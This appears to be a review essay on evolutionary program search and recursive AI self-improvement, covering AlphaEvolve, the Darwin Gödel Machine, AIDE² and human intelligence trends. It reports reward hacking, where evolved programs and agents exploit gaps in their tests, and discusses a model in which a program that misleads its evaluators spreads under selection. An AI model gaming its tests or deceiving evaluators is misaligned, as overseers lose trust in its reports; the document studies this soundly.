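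Google uses several of the programs that AlphaEvolve found. One assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Another speeds up an operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it has slightly sped up the development of its own future versions.

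The two percentages imply that the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. A 1% gain is also small compared with the growth in training compute. Epoch AI measured fivefold yearly growth for frontier training runs, which amounts to 1% in little more than two days. If each new generation of models cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations.

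A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses. The system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. It cut the errors of a program that detects genetic variants by 30%, and designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. Google had offered the system to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), and some had results by May. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year.

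These figures compare AlphaEvolve's programs with the ones they replaced, so they don't show how much another method could have gained with the same effort. One result from 2026 does separate AlphaEvolve's contribution from that of the researchers using it. The number of operations needed to multiply two large *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to some power, and mathematicians have been lowering the best known value of that power since 1969. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reduced it from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They first rewrote the problem so that gradient descent could handle about seven million parameters instead of 25,000, which gave 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then refined their program, which gave the other 40%.

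In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lowered the exponent again, to 2.37115924, with a gradient-based method adapted to the problem's structure. All these gains are theoretical. Even for matrices with a million rows, the lower exponent that Dupont and colleagues found would save only about 0.2% of the operations, and in practice much larger overheads that the exponent leaves out would outweigh that saving.

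*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source evolutionary search that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. A different system, also called CodeEvolve (Singh, 2026), sped up seven slow functions in a large business program by an average factor of 15. On two of these functions, asking a language model once did at least as well.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (2026), Gu, Kemeny and colleagues used evolutionary search to design circuits for quantum computers. On seven of eight tasks, the new circuits needed significantly fewer qubits (units of quantum memory) and also fewer Toffoli gates, a type of operation that accounts for much of the computing resources required. On the eighth, the search found a new design that made a previously impractical method usable.

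Ordinary computers can test quantum programs only on small or restricted cases, which would normally rule out a search for larger ones. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026), teams of AI agents got around this by writing programs along with proofs, in the proof-checking language Lean, that the programs were correct and used the resources the agents claimed. One program does quantum arithmetic 290 times as efficiently as earlier programs. The agents shared ideas through wikis and organised conferences, so their search resembles a research community more than an archive with parents and offspring. But any evolutionary search could use proofs this way if people can state exactly what a program should do.

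People still contribute a good deal to these searches. For AlphaEvolve, they write the problem description, the first program and the fitness function. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. Setup can take far longer when nobody knows in advance what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to discover which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Somebody also has to check the results. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* explains that a mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who can certify it.

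### Does evolution do the work?

A language model can write good programs without any evolutionary search, so the results above don't show how much selection adds. Novikov and colleagues tested this by giving the model the same initial program every time instead of drawing parents from the archive. This version did clearly worse with the same amount of compute on both problems they tried. But the model never revised its own programs in this version, so the comparison can't show whether a large archive works better than asking the model to improve its latest attempt.

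Several studies in 2026 made stricter comparisons, based on tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Developers usually pay by the token. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five problems, using OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini. For comparison, they had the model write 8,000 separate programs for each problem from its description alone, and kept the best.

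An evolutionary search has to show the model its parent and other programs from the archive, so each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens. A program written from the description alone took 4,000 to 6,000. Earlier studies had usually given both sides the same number of programs, which gave evolution about six times the budget. The table shows how much better evolution's best program scored under each rule, across the three methods:

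| Problem | Lead with equal numbers of programs | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Sending data between clouds | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Placing language models on processors | 0% | 0% |

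Evolution had a large advantage only on the first problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that this problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones, whereas on the other problems starting afresh works almost as well. Their figures may understate what evolution can do, because they compared the two methods only up to the budget for sampling 8,000 separate programs. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving, while evolution was still getting better.

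The table leaves out programs that exploited gaps in the fitness function. On the scheduling problem, one method at first appeared to beat sampling by a factor of five, but its best program scheduled only three of 300 transactions, and the fitness function didn't check for the rest. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all left out transactions this way. Once Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the method's lead over sampling shrank to 2%.

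*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, shows how much luck affects these comparisons. It ran each of the three methods 40 times, with 200 programs per run, whereas most published studies judge a method from one to three runs. On the problem of sending data between clouds, the method that came last when judged on a single run came first when each was judged on its best of 40. The best way to divide a budget among runs also varied. On one problem, with a tenth of the full budget, one method did best with four long runs and another with 36 short ones.

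This second paper counts programs instead of tokens and keeps the official scores on the scheduling problem, even for programs that cheated. It therefore ranks one method far ahead on scheduling, while the token comparison finds hardly any difference between the three methods.

Neither paper tests the simplest alternative, which is to have the model revise one program repeatedly. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 40 programming contest problems that have no known exact solution and on which better programs earn more points. Each method started with only the problem statement and could use 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, which cost about four dollars. Methods could test their programs on five public cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. Xu and colleagues committed to their predictions before each experiment.

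| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Write separate programs and keep the best | 96 | 1426 |
| Evolve an archive (ShinkaEvolve) | 27 | 1402 |
| Revise one program throughout | 36 | 1458 |
| Grow a tree of drafts and improve the best (AIDE) | 47 | 1429 |
| Revise one program for six turns, then start again | 54 | 1560 |
| Revise in short attempts, mostly starting from the best so far (FlashEvolve) | 41 | 1542 |

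The archive method, adapted from an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, did no better than writing separate programs. Both did clearly worse than the two methods that revise in short attempts. The scores of those two were too close to rank. In another batch, the archive method OpenEvolve finished about 200 points behind both short-attempt methods.

Part of the reason is that the archive method used many tokens per program. It used about 22,000, close to what Oved and colleagues found for OpenEvolve, and programs from the archive filled almost half of each prompt. It also gained less from each program it tested. Even with twice the tokens, it stayed 108 points behind FlashEvolve.

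The two teams seem to disagree about archives, since evolution usually came out slightly ahead of sampling in one study and level with it in the other. The size of the budget may explain this. Oved and colleagues compared the methods at 28 to 48 million tokens, enough for an archive method to test a thousand programs or more. With 600,000 tokens it can test fewer than 30, and a nearly empty archive is little help. The studies also used different models and problems. Oved and colleagues didn't test repeated revision, so their large gain on the triangle problem could come from revising good programs, with or without an archive.

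Repeated revision is itself a simple form of selection, because the best program so far becomes the parent of the next, so these studies give little reason to think that selection is useless. They suggest that a large and varied population isn't worth maintaining when a language model writes the changes and the budget is small. Blind mutation needs variety because nothing guides it toward changes that help, whereas a language model can use error messages as a guide. The model fully repaired a partly failing program on its next try 52% of the time when it was given detailed results and error messages, and 36% of the time when Xu and colleagues hid them. This supports Turing's hope that diagnosing a weakness would help to cure it, although the final scores with and without this feedback were too close to tell apart.

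Populations may still be useful for combining ideas. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model extending one answer at a time rarely produces anything outside the range of answers to which it assigns high probability, but that splicing parts of two answers together can take the search outside that range. Their method also divides each problem into smaller goals that a computer or another model can check, and chooses pairs of parent answers that meet different goals. With the same amount of computing, it beat both majority voting and a standard tree search on mathematics and programming problems. Recombination may explain only part of the improvement, because the smaller goals also give the search more informative scores.

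The contest programs also meet the conditions in Yampolskiy's challenge about difficulty and starting from scratch, because the contests give people at least several hours and the methods began without any existing program. But the model could write working programs in a single attempt, and selection then improved them. Gradient descent on human code produced most of the software. Nobody has evolved programs of that length by random mutation.

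### General intelligence from a simple start

No evolutionary search has produced anything close to general intelligence from a simple start. EQU's 19 instructions amount to about 90 bits, while Worden allows up to ten million bits for the design of an animal brain. AutoML-Zero went further by evolving a program that learns, but after the search had tried a trillion candidates, that program could only sort small pictures into two groups. The searches with the most impressive results started with a language model that already had broad abilities and used it to improve programs for one task at a time.

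This is weak evidence that the goal is out of reach, because nobody has seriously attempted it and no training run has come near the compute in Cotra's evolution anchor. Nobody has also built a series of tests that each reward a small step and together lead all the way to general intelligence, as Avida's eight simpler functions led to its hardest one.

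## Can AI systems speed up the search by designing their successors?

AlphaEvolve slightly shortened the training of the language models it runs on, but in most evolutionary searches the variation operator stays the same throughout. A search can instead have candidates write the next candidates. If selection then favours better designers, the variation operator improves too, and each generation might gain more than the one before. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes testing for this kind of recursion by asking whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

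An early attempt called STOP took a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and gave it its own code to improve. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. Losses can compound as well as gains, because a designer that makes its successor slightly worse also leaves it less able to repair the damage.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

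Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their candidates are coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. The search changes only the software. Each round has five steps:

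1. The system draws a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents go on to 200.
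5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

Parent selection strongly favors agents with few children. An agent that solves half of the tasks and already has nine working children is about as likely to be selected as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and $22,000. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent could view or replace only whole files, while its descendants could view chosen lines, replace short passages, and make several attempts at a task before picking the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

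Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the newest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row isolates the effect of recursion. With improved agents writing the changes, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent wrote them all. This is good evidence that the variation operator improved, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as the version with a fixed designer, which cost about $10,000, and the gap on Polyglot is only five tasks. (Three runs of the full system on Polyglot did average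 40.7%, with little variation.)

The archive helped far more here than in the programming contests that Xu and colleagues studied. One likely reason is that a coding agent edits its own code, so a bad edit makes it worse at making later edits. A bad edit to an ordinary program doesn't affect the model that writes the next one.

Much of the system stayed fixed, including the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents. The benefits also depended on which language model the agents used. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the agent that had evolved with o3-mini raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The model that diagnosed failures on SWE-bench had access to its private tests, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no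 sign that agents had memorised answers.

The method also assumes that an agent with a better coding score is better at rewriting itself. This is plausible for coding agents, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system to other kinds of task by letting agents also rewrite the procedure that generates improvements.

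### AIDE² and the ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that improves agents for AI research. Each candidate agent gets a fixed sum of money to spend on tasks such as training a model or writing an algorithm for a difficult planning problem. It sees public scores while it works but is graded on hidden data. An outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier agents, then rewrites the best one so far. The new version replaces the old one if its grade is higher.

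In eight days, AIDE² produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people at the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat Weco AI's agent on four sets of tasks not used in selection, including one on weather forecasting. However, the search had a head start because its first agent was a simplified version of an agent that people had already designed.

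Selecting agents by their grades could have favoured reward hacking, in which agents exploit flaws in tests. To check, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small pieces of code, then put that code into complete training programs to see whether the speedups remained. They counted reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases for the first agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the human-designed one. The final and human-designed agents differ by only three cases, but the fall from 55% to 32% is substantial, and the search had not selected for it.

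The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, whereas the first always edited its best program. It also gives the language model short summaries of earlier work instead of the full history, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter. At least one part of the agent is useless. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs and found that its rule against choosing programs with lucky high scores had never changed a choice. Xu and colleagues point out that the agent's budget doesn't include the eight-day search that produced it.

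The main run was not recursive by the survey's test, because the human-designed agent wrote all 99 rewrites. The accepted changes improved the code it was editing but not the agent itself. Srikanth and colleagues tested separately whether an evolved agent would be a better designer, in what they call an ignition test. Starting from the best agent found in the first 50 steps, they had either that agent or the human-designed one write the next 50 versions, and ran each arrangement three times. The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent as designer and 0.782 with the human-designed one. Runs with the evolved agent came close to their final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs are too few to rule out luck, and more would have been too expensive.

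Other evidence from 2026 is less favourable. *Dalek* cites Wang and colleagues, who found that, with equal feedback and computing, automatically rewriting an agent's software doesn't consistently beat giving the model more computing for each task. They also found that the gains had limited carryover to new tasks.

### Harris's theory of designed descendants

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that, without mutation, selection can never lower a population's average fitness. In each generation the average rises by

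variance of fitness / average fitness.

Mutation adds a second term, the average difference in fitness between offspring and their parents, which is usually negative for living things. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers programs that design their successors and can change almost everything about them in a single generation.

In his model, the possible programs form a branching tree, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. People set each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing its successors get, but they don't control which successors it designs.

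Suppose program A does its own job very well but designs poor successors, while program B does its own job poorly but designs good successors. A has a fitness of 3, meaning that people run three successors for each copy of it, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generation | A's line | B's line | A's share | Average fitness |
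|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 43% | 1.57 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 27% | 1.73 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 0.6% | 1.99 |

Average fitness falls from 2 to 1.25 in the first step, instead of rising to 2.5 as Fisher's formula predicts, because most of the new programs descend from A, which designed them badly. The outcome depends on the *lineage exponent*, the factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies per generation in the long run. A's is 1 and B's is 2, so B's line takes over. A descendant can't have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line includes everything the descendant produces. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a practical counterpart, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well whole branches of related agents perform.

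Fitness may not rise even in the long run, and it falls forever if every program designs a slightly worse successor. Harris proves that average fitness converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, whose descendants are all identical to it. If each program instead has only a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, the long-run geometric average of fitness is guaranteed only to be at least η times the maximum. With η at 10%, it could stay at a tenth of the maximum. An archive provides some of the same protection as locking, because a bad redesign can't erase a good agent.

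Fitness also differs from usefulness to people. Suppose evaluators allocate computing in proportion to how they rate each program, and one program is worth 6 and rated 6, while another is worth 5 but misleads the evaluators into rating it 7. If both copy themselves unchanged, the misleading program gains on the other by a factor of 7/6 per generation, and after 30 generations it is about 100 times as common. In Harris's own model, capability and deception evolve independently and both add to fitness, so selection maximises both.

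Harris suggests that replacing human judgement with objective tests would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators. The tests would still reward programs that exploit flaws in them. His model leaves out many things, including programs that communicate or share code and people who change the rules when they notice a problem.

### Is designed evolution still Darwinian?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and hungry for power. He relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. These conditions don't specify who does the selecting or which traits are selected. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from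 reproducing, and many breeds became obedient.

Boudry and Friederich, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, treat evolution as Darwinian to different degrees along several dimensions. In a typical Darwinian population, mutations are random and mostly small, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody chooses the survivors. AI developers, by contrast, can predict some of the effects of a change, replace whole designs at once, borrow ideas from competitors, and decide which systems to release. AI systems that improved themselves would probably also plan their own evolution, making it even less Darwinian.

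If this is right, the selfishness of wild animals is a poor basis for predicting the character of AI systems. Forecasts of speed also lose support, because Worden's speed limit and Cotra's evolution anchor both describe a process without foresight.

The mathematics of selection still applies no matter what produces the variation, and selectors can choose only by what they can detect. Breeders who knew nothing of genes sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, as Boudry and Friederich mention. The misleading program in the example above spreads similarly, because evaluators can't tell its real worth from its apparent worth. The program doesn't need any aims to spread, so the example avoids Boudry and Friederich's objection that the argument is circular because an AI must already have selfish aims in order to hide them.

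Boudry and Friederich's better reply is that selfishness could build up gradually only if designers failed to notice and counteract it at every stage. Whether they would notice depends on how well they can inspect systems designed by other AI systems, and Harris's model doesn't address this because it leaves out human reactions. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI would be safe, since an army could select for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without human control and competed for resources would be very dangerous.

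### Would the gains accelerate?

Chalmers suggested that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, each generation could improve on the last by at least the same percentage. As evidence, he cited Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in intelligence over an average person enabled him to design a computer, when the average person would design nothing important.

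Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that one example from the earliest days of computing can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and most of what he says is compatible with a smaller speed-up.

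Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, progress in computer chips per unit of research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent far more on research. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves and would affect AI researchers as much as human ones.

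Better designers could still outrun it. Suppose each doubling of the agents' ability takes *k* times as much research as the one before, but also makes the agents *m* times as productive. If the first doubling takes a year, the *n*th takes

(*k*/*m*)ⁿ⁻¹ years.

If *k*/*m* is 0.8, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in theory infinitely many fit into five years. If it is 1.25, the doublings slow down, and the tenth takes more than seven years. Ideas can get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether doublings speed up or slow down. Thorstad acknowledges that Tom Davidson and David Roodman include diminishing returns in their models of explosive growth.

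For chips, an 18-fold fall in research productivity over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the last. If agents followed the same pattern, progress would accelerate only when a doubling of their ability made them more than 14% more productive as designers. Nobody has measured either number for AI agents. The ignition test came closest by checking whether a better research agent is also a better designer, and it found no clear difference.

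Thorstad also cites research showing that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. How discouraging this is depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, every 400 points of Elo rating multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. General intelligence has no agreed scale, so claims that it grows exponentially are as hard to support as claims that it grows linearly.

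Experiments may be a tighter limit than ideas. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that if nine tenths of a process become instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In searches over agents, testing accounts for most of the cost. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and about 41 of the 80 agents reached that stage, so testing took roughly $14,000 of a total of at least $22,000. Srikanth and colleagues likewise report that evaluating a rewrite costs far more than proposing it. A designer that wrote equally good changes instantly would therefore save little.

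A better designer would need fewer tests. AIDE² accepted its seventh and last improvement at step 85, so a designer that got every rewrite right could have made the same seven improvements with seven tests instead of 85. It might also find larger improvements. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system, ELITE, that builds each new agent by reasoning about code, without running the candidates on tasks. This removes most of the work of testing, but it also removes selection, so nothing in the loop corrects a designer whose reasoning is wrong.

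AIDE²'s record fits diminishing returns. Its first two improvements took six steps, its last two took 38, and the final 14 steps produced none. This is weak evidence about recursion because the designer never changed.

Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor AIDE² trained a new language model, though a search for greater intelligence would probably have to make its largest gains there. Zhang and colleagues left training out because it takes so much computing. If designing a model takes a month and training it takes another, an instant designer can at most double the speed of the search, unless it also shortens the training. Trials on small models would help, and a better designer might learn more from each trial, but some improvements appear only at full size. Faster training would need better algorithms or more chips and power, and Thorstad doubts that AI could make mining, factory construction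 and power generation thousands of times more efficient overnight.

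## Is the growth of intelligence across human generations a good guide?

People can do far more today than they could 10,000 years ago, and for most of the twentieth century each generation scored higher on intelligence tests than its parents had. These gains came from three separate processes. Natural selection slowly changed people's genes, better living conditions quickly raised their test scores, and culture let knowledge accumulate. Only the genetic change happened in the way an evolutionary search works, and it was by far the slowest. The gains made over 25-year human generations are therefore weak grounds for expecting much more from programs whose generations last a second or a month.

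### Ten thousand years of genetic change

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analyses the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. It looks for gene variants whose frequency changed more than migration and chance could explain. It also tracks *polygenic scores*, which add up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years, and most of the rise came more than 2,000 years ago.

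This is probably a small change in IQ points. The predictor in *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* (2022), which draws on tests of 269,867 people, explained about 5.2% of the variation in intelligence. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15. If the score that Akbari and colleagues used is about as accurate, one standard deviation of it corresponds to 15 × √0.052, or 3.4 IQ points, and the whole rise to about 2.5. Over some 345 generations of 29 years, the average gain is less than a hundredth of a point per generation. Such a score misses most of the genetic variation, so the true change may have been quite different. But even if it was ten times as large, the average gain was less than a tenth of a point per generation.

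It is also unclear what selection favoured. There are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age, and the variants that raise the genetic score for intelligence overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk factors for diabetes, so selection may have had more to do with diet than with thinking. Akbari and colleagues found no change in the score for brain volume. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (2022) adds that genetic studies of intelligence partly measure how well people do in Western schools.

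The trend seems real. Akbari and colleagues found the same rise in the related score for years of schooling when they used effects measured in East Asians, a result that ancient migrations within Europe can't explain. But selection didn't always favor a higher score, and in Iceland it lowered the score over the last century. Akbari and colleagues also found that directional selection of any kind accounted for only about 2% of the changes in variant frequencies they measured.

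### Why exceptional parents have less exceptional children

Plant and animal breeders predict how far selection will move a trait in one generation with the *breeder's equation*:

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

*S* is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the average of their whole generation. *R*, the response, is how far their children's average lies above that same generation's average. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic effects that simply add up, so parents can pass them on.

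Suppose the heritability of IQ is 0.5, and that only roughly the top 6% of scorers have children, so that the parents average 130. *S* is then 30 points, *R* is 15, and the children average 115. People who score 130 usually have both favourable genes and good luck. The luck may lie in their upbringing, in how they felt on the day of the test, or in a combination of genes that works well but breaks up when they reproduce. Their children inherit the favourable genes but have, on average, only ordinary luck.

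The loss doesn't repeat if the children later pair up at random within their own group. The grandchildren also average 115, because the group's whole advantage is now genetic. If breeders instead choose parents who are again 30 points above their generation's average, those parents average 145 and the grandchildren average 130. Each round of this selection raises the mean by 15 points, even though the children score lower on average than their selected parents.

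Breeders can continue this way because children of the same parents vary. With the same heritability, the scores of children whose parents both score 130 have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so around one in eight scores higher than either parent. In practice the gains shrink, because selection gradually uses up the genetic variation it depends on.

The equation also works for programs, if *h*² stands for the share of the variation in scores that offspring inherit. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, each scored on one very unreliable test, this share was a tenth, so nine tenths of the winner's lead was luck. A developer can raise this share by testing each candidate more thoroughly, whereas an animal breeder also loses part of every gain to the reshuffling of genes.

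### The Flynn effect

The rise in IQ test scores, known as the Flynn effect, was far too fast for selection to explain. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) reports an average gain of three points per decade, with gains of three to four points on tests of fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and two on tests of crystallised intelligence (using what one has learned). According to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024), scores in the United States rose by three points per decade for about a century, and some countries averaged seven or eight.

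At three points per decade, scores rise 7.5 points in a 25-year generation. For selection to achieve this with a heritability of 0.5, parents would have to score 15 points above their generation's average, as they would if only the top 38% of people had children. Selection was nowhere near that strong. The Flynn effect raised scores in ten years by about as much as the polygenic score predicts for 10,000 years of selection.

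The usual explanations for the rise in IQ scores are better nutrition around birth, better medical care and better schooling, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024). High heritability doesn't rule these out, because it describes the differences between people who live in similar conditions. If every child in a country starts to eat better, the average can rise a lot while genes still explain half of the remaining differences.

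Researchers disagree about whether people have become more intelligent or only better at the tests. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) describes an argument that the gains in test scores are "hollow" because they differ so much between kinds of test, whereas a rise in general ability might be expected to raise scores together. Others answer that better conditions let people specialise, which would also produce uneven gains. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened, which fits either view.

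The gains have also slowed, stopped or reversed in several countries since the 1980s. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) reviews records from Nordic armies, which are especially useful because these armies test nearly every young man they call up. Danish scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s, mainly among the lowest scorers, and began to fall in the early 2000s. Finnish scores rose until 1997 and then fell. In Norway the gains lasted until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to drop sharply.

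Part of the decline may come from the tests. Young Norwegians do arithmetic on digital devices, and the vocabulary test contains outdated words. A recent study of the Norwegian armed forces suggests that changes in how the test works explain the trend better than changes in the test-takers. Where the decline is real, further improvements in nutrition and medicine may no longer raise scores much, although this explains a halt better than a fall. Two researchers attributed the Finnish decline to lower-scoring people having more children. The breeder's equation makes this unlikely as a main cause, because even a fall of one point per decade would require parents to average five points below their generation.

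For programs, the closest equivalent of the Flynn effect is training an unchanged design on better data. This can raise scores a lot, but none of the gain comes from selection.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is a closer human parallel to evolutionary search. A clinic fertilises several of a couple's eggs, reads each embryo's DNA, and implants the one with the highest polygenic score. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated the largest gain in intelligence this could produce. It assumed that predicted IQs among one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The figure corresponds to a perfect genetic predictor and a heritability of 0.5, since about half of the inherited variation in a population is between siblings.

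The gain is this standard deviation times the average score of the best of *N*, and that score grows very slowly with *N*. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for weaker predictors.

| Embryo chosen | Shulman and Bostrom's maximum, in IQ points | If the predictor explains 33% of variation | If it explains 5.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
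| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 6.1 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 19.7 | 7.8 |

The 33% comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on 2016 and 2017 technology. It is an estimate of how much of the variation common gene variants could explain if researchers knew the effect of every one. The predictor built from data on 269,867 people explained only 5.2%, so using it to choose the best of ten embryos would gain less than four points.

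Even that is probably too generous, because some genetic variants predict a child's test scores only through the home that parents who carry them create. A couple's embryos would all grow up with the same parents, so this part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. Studies that compare family members can separate this effect from that of the child's own genes, but Akbari and colleagues note that these studies are still much smaller than ordinary ones.

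Shulman and Bostrom also estimated that picking the best of ten embryos in each generation would add less than 65 IQ points after five generations and less than 130 after ten, because the returns diminish. With ordinary reproduction, ten generations would take about 250 years. If scientists learned to grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, a generation might take six months or less, and ten generations no more than five years.

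This would make human reproduction much like an evolutionary search, with the same weakness. The polygenic score is a proxy test, and the embryos wouldn't grow up between rounds, so researchers couldn't check that it still worked. Researchers fit these scores to people alive today. After several rounds of strong selection, the embryos would have combinations of variants that no living person has, and the score's predictions for them might be badly wrong. The search for brighter fluorescent proteins failed in this way once it had moved far from the proteins its predictor was trained on.

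### Is breeding an extendible method?

Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. He says ordinary reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because although it produces human-level intelligence, getting better at it would not give parents more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. He expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible.

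The idea supports the second step of Chalmers's argument for superintelligence. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend the method, and doing so will produce AI above the human level. As Chalmers says, two parts of this are true by definition, so the step depends on whether the method is extendible.

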